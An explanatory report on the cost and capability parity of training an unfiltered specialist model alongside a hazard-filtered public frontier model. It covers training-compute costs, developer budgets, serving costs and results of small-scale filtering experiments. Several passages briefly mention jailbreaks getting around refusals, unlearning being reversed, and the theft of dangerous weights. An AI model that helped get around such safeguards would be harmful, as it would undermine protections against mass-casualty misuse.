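# Training a second, unfiltered frontier model beside a hazard-filtered one: cost and capability parity

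## Filtered and unfiltered models, and what parity means

Large language models get most of their knowledge from the text they are trained on. A developer worried about misuse can remove the most dangerous material from that text before training, such as working attack code or methods for making a pathogen more contagious. That makes the model less useful to criminals, but also to vaccine researchers and network defenders. One remedy is to train a second model on the complete data and give only vetted users access to it. Whether this is sensible depends mostly on what the second model costs and whether it can stay as good as the model everyone else uses.

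### Pretraining, post-training and hazard filtering

Developers build a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that make it up, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The average error is called the loss, and a lower loss on a subject means the model is better at predicting text about it. According to OpenAI's summary of the training content for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, the text alone came to more than 10 trillion tokens.

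Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a document on almost any topic but does not behave much like an assistant. Post-training is all the training after that. For example, according to Google, pretraining for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, used web documents, code, images, audio and video, while post-training used instructions paired with responses, data on human preferences and examples of tool use. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. Post-training shapes how a model uses its knowledge, but most of that knowledge is already in the base model. Hazard filtering, the removal of material that could help cause mass harm, therefore happens before pretraining starts.

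Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per parameter per token. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models of 800 million parameters on about 16.2 billion tokens, which comes to roughly 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Only about 1% of those tokens dealt with the subjects they wanted to be able to withhold. Filtering out that text therefore saves about 1% of the compute, and training a second, unfiltered model from scratch repeats the other 99%.

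*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that used a classifier to score every document in a pretraining dataset for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team removed the documents above a threshold and pretrained models from scratch on the rest. They had no labelled examples to test their classifiers on, so they had a language model write harmful answers to questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, and harmless answers to ordinary science questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written definition of harmful content, did best on these, with an F1 score (which penalises both missed documents and false alarms) of 0.96 out of 1. Running it over the whole dataset would have cost too much, so the team used a much smaller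 classifier that scored 0.94.

Those scores probably overstate how well the classifiers work. When Chen and colleagues added the prompted model as a second check on real pretraining data, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained with no filtering at all. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

An aggressive threshold removes ordinary chemistry and biology along with the weapons material, which was the main damage that Chen and colleagues saw. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports a better trade-off from filtering individual tokens than from filtering whole documents.

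Training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves the knowledge in place, and users keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusals. "Unlearning", which tries to erase a subject from a finished model, tends to be reversed by further training on a few examples. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) argues that filtering is a safeguard that survives tampering. A plain-language companion post, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, from EleutherAI, the non-profit group involved in that work, explains that even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to be much help with something it knows nothing about. This argument has an obvious gap, because a model with a search engine can look up some of what it never learned.

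### One recipe, trained twice

In a duplicate run, the developer would choose an architecture and a training recipe, pretrain a model on filtered data, and release it to everyone. It would then run the same recipe again with the withheld material included, and give only vetted users access to the resulting model. If it did this for every generation, it would have two lines of models, one public and one specialist.

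Filtering shortens the dataset, so even with the same recipe, the public model would train on less text than the unfiltered one. Chen and colleagues, who trained filtered and unfiltered models in pairs, drew the filtered set from a larger pool, so that extra harmless text replaced what the filter removed and both models trained on the same number of examples.

Biosecurity and computer security professionals want the withheld material because attack and defence draw on the same facts. Roland and colleagues point out that the knowledge needed to manufacture vaccines overlaps with that needed to develop biological weapons, and that a person who knows how to fortify a computer system knows a good deal about breaking into one. A defender who finds a flaw in a program often has to show that an attacker could exploit it before anyone will prioritise fixing it. A biologist preparing for an outbreak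 needs to know which mutations would let a virus spread faster or escape immunity. When Google launched Gemini 4 Argon, it credited the model with finding a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*).

This kind of arrangement gives different users separately trained models with different capabilities. Roland and colleagues, a group at AE Studio with co-authors at Anthropic, call it a "gold standard" for access control but prohibitively expensive at frontier scale, and they propose a way to get several sets of capabilities from a single training run.

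Their verdict on cost may not apply to a developer that wants only one public model and one specialist model, and so needs two training runs. They have in mind a developer that serves many combinations of capabilities and needs a separate run for each, and in their main experiments there were five. They also base the verdict on earlier estimates of training costs and do not calculate the cost of a second run themselves. Two runs may still be too expensive, but deciding that requires actual figures.

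### What developers do now

It is hard to tell which developers filter for hazards today. The natural place to look is the system card or model card, where a developer describes a model's training, testing and safeguards. Anthropic (2026), in the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, mentions several filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification", but names no hazardous subject in its account of the training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering, and the only purpose it gives is to reduce personal information. The separate summary of Astra's training content adds that OpenAI filtered the text "for quality and safety". Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) lists only pornographic content, violent content and child sexual abuse material as filtering targets.

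Any of these companies may be filtering out weapons or hacking material under a heading like "safety" or "classification", but none of these documents states this. EleutherAI noted in 2025 that some developers, such as OpenAI with its freely downloadable gpt-oss models, reported filtering for safety, but none described their methods. Chen and colleagues, who described the Anthropic experiment, do not say whether any released Claude model uses their filter.

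These companies' models still have a lot of dangerous ability after whatever filtering the companies do. OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" on its own cybersecurity scale, meaning that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups with chemical or biological weapons.

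No frontier developer appears to have announced a duplicate training run as of December 2026. The closest equivalent is a single model with two levels of safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Fable is open to everyone, and when its classifiers detect a request about certain topics in cybersecurity or biology, the system blocks the request or sends it to an older, weaker model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of release. Mythos has the relevant safeguards lifted. It went first to partners that defend critical software, and a similar programme for vetted biologists was to follow. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions describes the same arrangement.

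Other developers also have programmes for vetted defenders. OpenAI planned to open Astra's most advanced cybersecurity work first to a group of testers, then to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Google has Fairwind, which Flynn (2026) describes in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* as a limited-access programme for governments and trusted partners. Kovacs reports that Google released Gemini 4 Argon to a select group of cyber defenders through Fairwind.

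Anthropic's arrangement is hard for a second training run to improve on. Vetted users get the company's strongest model without waiting for another to be trained, and Anthropic pays for only one pretraining run. But the public product runs on the same weights as the dangerous one, so safety depends on the classifiers working and on nobody stealing the weights. Anthropic considers its cybersecurity safeguards extremely difficult to break, though not impossible. It is less confident about theft, and thinks a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities.

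A filtered public model would make jailbreaks much less rewarding. It would protect less against theft, because the specialist model's weights would still exist and a thief would target those instead.

### Three kinds of parity

Parity means equality with the best public model of the moment. A specialist model can have it in some respects and lack it in others, so it helps to keep three kinds apart:

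- Parity inside the filtered subject: the specialist model does at least as well as the best public model on the withheld topics, such as virology.
- Parity outside the filtered subject: it does as well on everything else, including coding, mathematics and general reasoning.
- Parity over time: the specialist line keeps up as new public models come out. The measure of this is the lag, the time between a public release and the specialist release that matches it.

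Suppose a developer releases a filtered model to the public in January and, on the same day, gives a group of virologists an unfiltered version trained on the full data. The unfiltered version is better at virology and equally good at coding. In July a stronger public model comes out, but its unfiltered version isn't ready until the following January. Until then, the virologists have the best model for virology questions but a weaker one than the public has for writing their analysis software. Their model has parity inside the filtered subject but not outside it, and the unfiltered line lags the public one by six months.

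Even in virology, an older specialist model might lose its lead to a public one. Research in any science also takes statistics, programming and long chains of reasoning, and the public model could be good enough at those to overtake the specialist.

Parity also depends on which version of the public model is used for comparison. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 when Fable 5's classifiers do not trigger, and about as well as the older Opus 4.8 when they do. A virologist choosing between models therefore has to compare the specialist model with what the public product delivers on restricted subjects, which can be the performance of an older model.

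### The compute ratio

Raw losses are awkward to compare across subjects, because some kinds of writing are more predictable than others and each further drop in loss takes more compute than the one before. Roland and colleagues therefore translate losses into compute. They train a reference model R on all the data and, for each subject D, fit a curve L(s) that gives the reference's loss on that subject after s training steps. The compute ratio of another model M is then

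CR(M, D) = L⁻¹(ℓ(M, D)) / L⁻¹(ℓ(R, D))

Here ℓ is a model's final loss on text from the subject that the developer kept out of training, and L⁻¹, the inverse of the curve, maps a loss to the step at which the reference reached it. The ratio is the fraction of its training compute that the reference had used when it was as good at the subject as M is.

Suppose the reference trains for 10,000 steps and its loss on virology follows L(s) = 1 + 100/√s. It finishes at a loss of 2.00, and a filtered model finishes at 2.25. The reference reached 2.25 at step 6,400, because 100/√6,400 = 1.25. The filtered model's compute ratio is therefore 6,400/10,000, or 0.64, even though its loss is only an eighth higher.

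When Roland and colleagues trained small models on children's stories sorted by topic, the filtered models scored 0.99 on a retained topic (alien encounters) and 0.65 on a removed one (deadlines and time limits). Ideally, a filtered model would score at least 1 on every retained topic and 0 on every removed one. It is unlikely to reach 0, because ordinary grammar and vocabulary already help it predict the text of, for example, a virology paper.

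In a duplicate run, the specialist model would be the reference, so its ratio would be 1 on every subject. The public model's ratio would show how much capability it lost through filtering, including the intended loss in the filtered subject and unintended losses in others. The ratio cannot measure parity over time, because the specialist model would then be competing with a later public model, probably trained with more compute and a better recipe. It also measures only how well a model predicts text. Roland and colleagues accept that this may not give a complete picture, and a virologist will care more about whether the model's suggestions work in the laboratory.

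## The cost of a second training run

A rough price estimate for a second run requires only the amount of computation, the speed of the chips and the hourly cost of each chip. Developers keep most of these figures secret, so any estimate is a wide range.

### Working out the bill

As a formula, the rule of thumb for pretraining compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens. The six comes from the two halves of a training step. Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to change the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The formula counts only "active" parameters because many large models use just some of their parameters for any given token, and the idle ones take up memory but hardly any computation. A model with 2 trillion active parameters and 42 trillion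 training tokens would need about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, turn FLOP into money like this:

Cost = C / (P × u × 3600) × p

P is the peak speed, in FLOP per second, of a GPU, the kind of chip that most developers train on. The utilisation, u, is the share of that peak that the run achieves, which is well below 1 because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. There are 3,600 seconds in an hour, and p is the price of renting one GPU for an hour.

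A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $800 million on Nvidia H100s at $2 per GPU-hour. An H100 has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so at 35% utilisation it performs about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, and the run would need about 400 million GPU-hours.

Denain and Wu assume that utilisation in pretraining is between 15% and 35% and that a GPU-hour costs between $1.50 and $3.00. Those ranges move the bill a lot:

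| Utilisation | GPU-hours | At $1.50 | At $2.00 | At $3.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 936 million | $1.4 billion | $1.9 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 25% | 562 million | $840 million | $1.1 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 35% | 401 million | $600 million | $800 million | $1.2 billion |

The $800 million example is near the low end of the plausible costs. Denain and Wu treat the ends of their ranges as 10th and 90th percentiles. If both inputs vary independently in that way, the median cost of this run is about $1.3 billion, with an 80% interval from roughly $750 million to $2.2 billion. But they chose low utilisation figures because they were mostly pricing runs by Chinese companies on the H800, which has the H100's peak speed but slower connections between chips. A frontier developer with better hardware probably achieves more than 15% utilisation. It can also save money by using less precise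 arithmetic. Denain and Wu put the peak speed for 8-bit numbers at 1.513 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which would cut the $800 million to about $520 million.

A price of $2 per H100-hour seems realistic for 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute that year. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the company's fleet grew over the same year from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s to 1.74 million. If the fleet grew at a steady rate, it averaged about 900,000 H100 equivalents, and OpenAI paid about $2 per H100-hour.

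Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30% that year, which would turn the $800 million into a little over $1 billion. Capacity at short notice may cost far more. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for a data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, plus part of a second one. Counting only the first site, that is $5.70 per H100-equivalent hour. The second site's capacity makes the true figure lower, but Epoch AI still suspects a large premium.

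A company that owns its chips, as Google does, pays less for a training run than one that rents them. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of the final training runs of up to 45 models, both from cloud rental prices and from hardware depreciation plus electricity. The rental-based estimates were about twice as high on average.

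More recent figures support this. A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. With the building cost spread over five years, without interest, the total is $8.5 billion a year. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt, so each would cost a little over $1 an hour. At that rate, the same run might cost an owner about $400 million.

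### How big is a flagship?

The least supported number in the example is 5 × 10²⁶. An estimate for an actual 2026 flagship would be better, but Epoch AI, which publishes the most widely used figures, does not seem to have one. It acknowledges that it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025.

xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. In 2024 Epoch AI found that the compute used in frontier training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. If that growth continued from Grok-3, a frontier run in December 2026 would use roughly 1.3 to 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP and cost $2 billion to $3 billion at the rates in the example.

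That extrapolation is unreliable because a developer's best model no longer necessarily comes from its biggest pretraining run. Each GPT model used to be about a hundred times the size of the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern. GPT-5 broke with it after the very large GPT-4.5 disappointed.

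So 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is a guess somewhere in the middle of the range. Cost is proportional to training compute, so at the same rates a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $160 million and one of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP would cost $3.2 billion. Cottier and colleagues expected the largest runs to pass $1 billion by 2027 because costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and the estimates here are roughly consistent with that forecast.

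### What the developer has already paid for

All of these figures are for a final training run, which produces a model for release. Before that run, a developer spends heavily on working out what to run. Denain and Wu list experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, tests of ideas that may not work, and models that are never released.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute it took to develop each. Among the improvements that needed significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. A developer that trains a second model with the same recipe can reuse all such improvements at no extra development cost, because it already developed them for the first model.

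A second run also saves on staff costs. Research staff, including their equity, accounted for 29–49% of the development cost of the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied closely (GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra). Most of that money pays for working out a training recipe. Repeating the recipe takes a crew to monitor the run and deal with hardware faults, and that crew already has experience from the first run.

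Denain and Wu argue that if most of the spending goes on exploration, a rival that learns what worked can reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. The original developer is best placed to do this because it has the code, the data and the logs.

The second run repeats nearly all of pretraining, because the withheld text is such a small part of the data. Branching, in which both models share a base and then train further on different data, would avoid most of that repetition. The new base model also needs its own post-training, including reinforcement learning, which can be expensive in itself. It needs safety testing too, probably more than the public model does, because its developers deliberately preserved its knowledge of pathogens.

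### The share of research spending

Denain and Wu could compare the cost of a final training run with the cost of everything that comes before it at three developers. For OpenAI, they had an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the company spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, they had the accounts that both companies had to publish when they sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

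The accounts listed R&D compute spending, the denominator, directly for the year to September 2025 at MiniMax and the year to June 2025 at Z.ai. To get the numerator, Denain and Wu looked up the models each company had released, shifting the window by a quarter because the spending comes months before the release. They took each model's FLOP from Epoch AI's database and converted it to dollars with the formula above. They ran the calculation 50,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

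| | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, 2024–25 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, 2024–25 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The error bars are wide because each of the 50,000 rounds applies one utilisation figure and one price to every model, so a wrong guess shifts the whole total instead of averaging out. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on a single video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is probably too low, because Denain and Wu removed Hailuo from the training total but could not remove its research costs from the R&D total.

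The 12.3% share for Z.ai may instead be too high, because the company's R&D figure covers only computing services bought from others and leaves out its own hardware.

If these shares hold for a frontier developer today, repeating every final training run would add about 10–20% to its R&D compute spending. That is a real expense, but far less than a doubling of development costs.

These figures may not hold for frontier developers today. They cover only three companies, and the only frontier figure, OpenAI's, is two years old. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, which may have raised the share that goes to final runs, or lowered it if most of that compute went to experiments. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend relatively more on final runs, since they can copy what works, but only MiniMax fits that expectation, not Z.ai.

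The estimate overstates the cost of a duplicate in other ways. OpenAI's 9.6% covers the final runs of all the models it released over about a year, but a developer that wanted a specialist version of only its flagship would repeat just one of those runs. The figure also includes post-training, so it is too high if the developer finds a way to reuse some of that work instead of repeating all of it.

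Denain and Wu warn that they measured spending, not computation. Final runs use chips more fully than experiments do, so they account for a larger share of actual FLOP than of spending. Spending is still the right measure for estimating the cost of a second run.

### Next to the budgets of 2026

Anthropic's accounts became public in October 2026, when it filed an S-1, the prospectus that a company must publish before it sells shares in the United States. It spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that $5.6 billion of that was spent in the second quarter. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per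 year*, puts third-quarter spending at nearly $10 billion, which is roughly three times the first-quarter amount.

OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

An $800 million run is 1.6% of OpenAI's budget for the year and 2% of Anthropic's spending at the third-quarter rate. Both companies spend much of their budgets on serving customers, so the run would take a larger share of R&D compute. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving in 2025. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for R&D and $2.7 billion on serving that year, but calls these estimates somewhat speculative. If about half of each company's compute still goes to R&D, the second run would take 3–4% of that half, or 11–14% if it cost $2.8 billion, the top of the range.

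This method is separate from Denain and Wu's, but the results are compatible. Neither result suggests that the richest developers couldn't afford a second run. For a smaller company, the same $800 million would be several times its entire R&D compute budget.

A duplicate run would cost $800 million, which is only 2% of the compute budget but is much larger relative to profits. Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third, which Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes to $5 billion of short-term compute. A duplicate run in that quarter would have more than doubled the loss, and managers who are about to sell shares to the public will notice an expense of that size.

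Anthropic could find the money for a second training run, but chips are harder to get. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) counts $131 billion on hand. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute.

### What else the chips could do

Anthropic writes in its S-1 that "the market for compute is intensely competitive". In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, even though the largest cloud companies were on course to invest nearly $700 billion that year. In a May 2026 analysis summarised in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Emberson and Sevilla found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

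When chips are scarce, the rental price understates the cost of a second run because the developer also gives up whatever else it would have done with those chips, such as training the next generation of models or answering customers' questions. Economists call this the opportunity cost.

The third column below shows how long 400 million GPU-hours would take if a developer's entire fleet did nothing else. The times are based on Epoch AI's estimates of the largest fleets, and the ranges on the 90% intervals for those estimates.

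| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | Days of the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 10 (8–13) |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 11 (7–17) |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 14 (10–20) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 17 (10–28) |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 27 (24–30) |

In practice, a run would occupy part of a fleet for much longer. Fleets have also grown since. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and another quadrupling would cut its ten days to two or three. But flagship runs may grow just as fast, which would leave the burden about the same.

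If the chips would otherwise have served customers, the developer loses revenue by using them for the second run. Forlini calculates that Anthropic took in a little over two dollars for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026. At that average, $800 million of compute corresponds to about $1.7 billion of revenue. The loss could be larger, because Forlini's ratio includes compute used for research, which earned nothing directly. It could also be smaller, because a developer short of chips would turn away its least valuable customers first. If the developer has already committed to renting the chips, it pays the $800 million either way, so the real cost of using them for the second run is only the lost revenue.

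The other possibility is that the duplicate takes chips away from research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model, which he takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, to describe how research effort and compute combine:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Progress depends on researchers' ideas as well as the compute to test them, so losing some compute slows progress less than proportionally. If a duplicate run takes 4% of a year's R&D compute, progress falls to 0.96^0.45, or about 98.2%, of what it would have been, a loss of about a week. If it takes 12%, the loss is nearly three weeks.

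The exponents are assumptions, and the calculation treats the loss as steady. A real training run takes a large block of chips for weeks or months, and may hold up one big job instead of slowing many small ones. It could also delay the release of the next public model. Still, the calculation gives a sense of scale. A developer in a close race might well refuse to lose even one week.

A second run would also have to compete with other safety work for compute. In one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). A duplicate run that took 3–4% of that compute over a year would use more than half as large a share. If the compute came from the existing safety allocation, the company would have to be confident that filtering does more good than the monitoring and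 testing it displaces.

All of this depends on chips staying scarce, and they may not. Anthropic has committed to $895.4 billion in future purchases, by Rijo's reading of the amended filing. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, notes that Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter and that demand for its products could be nearing saturation. If so, Anthropic would have more chips under contract than it could profitably use, and a second training run would add very little to what it was already paying.

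### Serving a model that few people use

After training, the developer has to keep the specialist model running. This costs more per user than running the public model because the specialist model has fewer users. To produce each token, the chips have to read the model's active parameters from memory. When many people use the model at once, the system batches their requests, and one read can serve many of them. With only a few users, each read serves few requests, so the chips spend most of their time fetching parameters and produce little output.

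Serving the second model also requires a minimum number of chips, however few people use it. A model with 10 trillion total parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 10 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the parameters alone fill 125 chips, and with working memory for users' documents, one copy might need 200. At $2 an hour around the clock, each chip costs $17,520 a year, and the copy costs $3.5 million. Ten copies, to cover busy periods and breakdowns, would cost $35 million a year.

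This is small next to $800 million, but it assumes light use. Security work with AI increasingly means leaving agents to search through code for hours. If each of 10,000 users kept the equivalent of one H100 busy all year, the bill would be $175 million. Most of that would be spent even with only the public model, because the same people would run their agents on it instead. The extra cost of serving two models comes from the capacity wasted by splitting users into a large group and a small one.

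Vetting applicants, monitoring for misuse and securing a second set of weights also cost money, but training is the larger recurring cost. A specialist line needs a new model for every generation it is supposed to match, so the developer spends the $800 million again each time.

### Who would pay

Divided among 10,000 vetted users, $800 million is $80,000 each. Among 100,000 it is $8,000. The number of users matters as much as everything in the cost formula:

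| Training bill | 1,000 users | 10,000 users | 100,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million (own chips) | $400,000 | $40,000 | $4,000 |
| $800 million | $800,000 | $80,000 | $8,000 |
| $2.8 billion | $2.8 million | $280,000 | $28,000 |

These prices cover one model generation and exclude serving. If a new model replaces the old one every six months, the annual cost is double these prices. Serving a user who keeps one H100 busy would add about $17,500 a year.

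A large drug company or bank could justify $80,000 a year for a specialist whose work it values at several times that, but a university virology group or the volunteers who maintain a free software library could not. These groups are among those a defensive programme most needs to reach. A developer that charged the full cost would probably lose many of them and have to divide that cost among the remaining customers.

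A more basic problem with charging vetted users is that a developer can already give them a full-strength model without a second run, as Anthropic does with Mythos. Virologists gain nothing from the public model's ignorance of virology. The second run is an expense of making the public model safer, and most of the benefit of that safety goes to people who will never use the specialist model, or any model.

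That makes it more reasonable to spread the cost widely. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion at an annual rate. A 1.2% surcharge on all its customers would pay for one $800 million run a year. A competitor that skipped the filtering could then undercut Anthropic by 1.2%, though customers who choose between models on quality may not care about a difference that small. An industry-wide rule would remove that disadvantage.

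Governments are the other obvious funders. They already pay for vaccines and the defence of public networks, and this kind of protection benefits people whether or not they contribute. Developers also have some experience with governments as users, since Google's Fairwind programme is open to them. One government could pay for a run outright, or several could split the cost and give their own laboratories and security agencies access to the model. At $800 million a run, ten governments would each pay $80 million per generation.

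While chips are short, $800 million would not fully compensate a developer for losing the use of 400 million GPU-hours. A government could help more by supplying the computing capacity, but it would then hold the weights of the more dangerous of the two models, at least during training, and the developer would have to trust its security. A government that pays would probably also want a say in who counts as a vetted user, which could be awkward for researchers in other countries.

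## How far filtering separates the two models

The value of a second run depends on how much the two models differ. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of that difference at frontier scale, but several groups have trained small models with and without data on a hazardous subject or a harmless stand-in for one. The unfiltered models do better on the subject that was filtered out and about equally well on everything else. The size of their advantage varies greatly between experiments.

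### Weapons-related knowledge

Filtering produced a small gap in the Anthropic experiment that Chen and colleagues describe. The unfiltered model scored 33.7% on WMDP and the filtered one 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, since each question has four options. They call the gap a 33% reduction because filtering removed a third of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point lead over guessing. The filtered model did not score significantly lower on any of their harmless tests (chemistry and biology, general knowledge, prose, code and mathematics), although the mathematics results were noisy. Chen and colleagues describe the models only as "medium" in size, and do not say how many tokens the models were trained on or what share the filter removed.

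A vetted biologist would gain very little from a second model that answers three more questions in a hundred. But the unfiltered model had learned few of the answers, so filtering could remove only a little. Filtering could remove much more from a frontier model.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were general web text, and the final 50 billion included extra instructional and specialist material. Each run took about 3 × 10²² FLOP.

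Their filter starts with a blocklist of about 6,000 technical terms that seldom occur outside discussions of hazardous biology. The strictest version removes every document that contains at least two of them, which removed 8.4% of documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in the final one. Less strict versions pass the flagged documents to a small classifier and restore those it scores as harmless. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered ones trained on some of the remaining documents twice.

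A model can score 46% on WMDP's biology questions by always picking the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a completion test, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. To check whether filtering had damaged other abilities, they used MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and three tests of common sense and reading.

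| Filter | Hazard questions, multiple choice | Hazard questions, completion | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only, both phases | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist only, then classifier added in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier, both phases | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

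On the completion test, the model trained with the strictest filter did no better than guessing. On multiple choice, the filtered models scored about half as far above guessing as the unfiltered model, perhaps because a model can rule out some wrong answers without knowing the subject. The general average fell by half a point under the strictest filter and rose slightly under the others. Most of that rise comes from a single reading test, and with only one model per filter, the rise could easily be due to chance.

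O'Brien and colleagues used at most 0.83% of their training compute for filtering. The share would be far smaller at frontier scale, because the compute a classifier needs depends on how much text it reads, not on the size of the model being trained. Running the same blocklist and classifier over 42 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or roughly 0.001% of a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run. Nearly all the expense of having two models therefore comes from training the second one.

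The gap between the models shrinks when the prompt includes the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when it was included.

This was an easy version of the task because the prompt always included an abstract containing the answer. The result suggests that a vetted virologist who already has the paper she needs would gain little from an unfiltered model. She would probably gain more when the answer is spread across hundreds of papers, or when she doesn't know what to search for. The experiment did not test whether a filtered model can reason about an entire unfamiliar field from a large set of documents.

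### Removing medicine, token by token

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, reports a much wider gap. Their models were too small to show any dangerous ability, so Rathi and Radford removed medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and treated biology as the neighbouring subject to keep. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. At the usual compute-optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the largest would have needed about 36 billion tokens.

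Rathi and Radford compared two ways of filtering. Their document filter dropped 18% of documents, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical. It also missed medical sentences in documents that were mostly about something else. Their token filter labeled each token separately. In one version, the model read the medical tokens but did not train on predicting them. In the stricter version, a placeholder replaced them, so the model never saw them.

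With placeholders, the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the compute. In compute-optimal training, compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, so 7,000 times less compute corresponds to 84 times fewer parameters. On medical text, the model trained with placeholders was therefore about as good as an unfiltered one with 22 million parameters, and the document-filtered model was about as good as one with 330 million.

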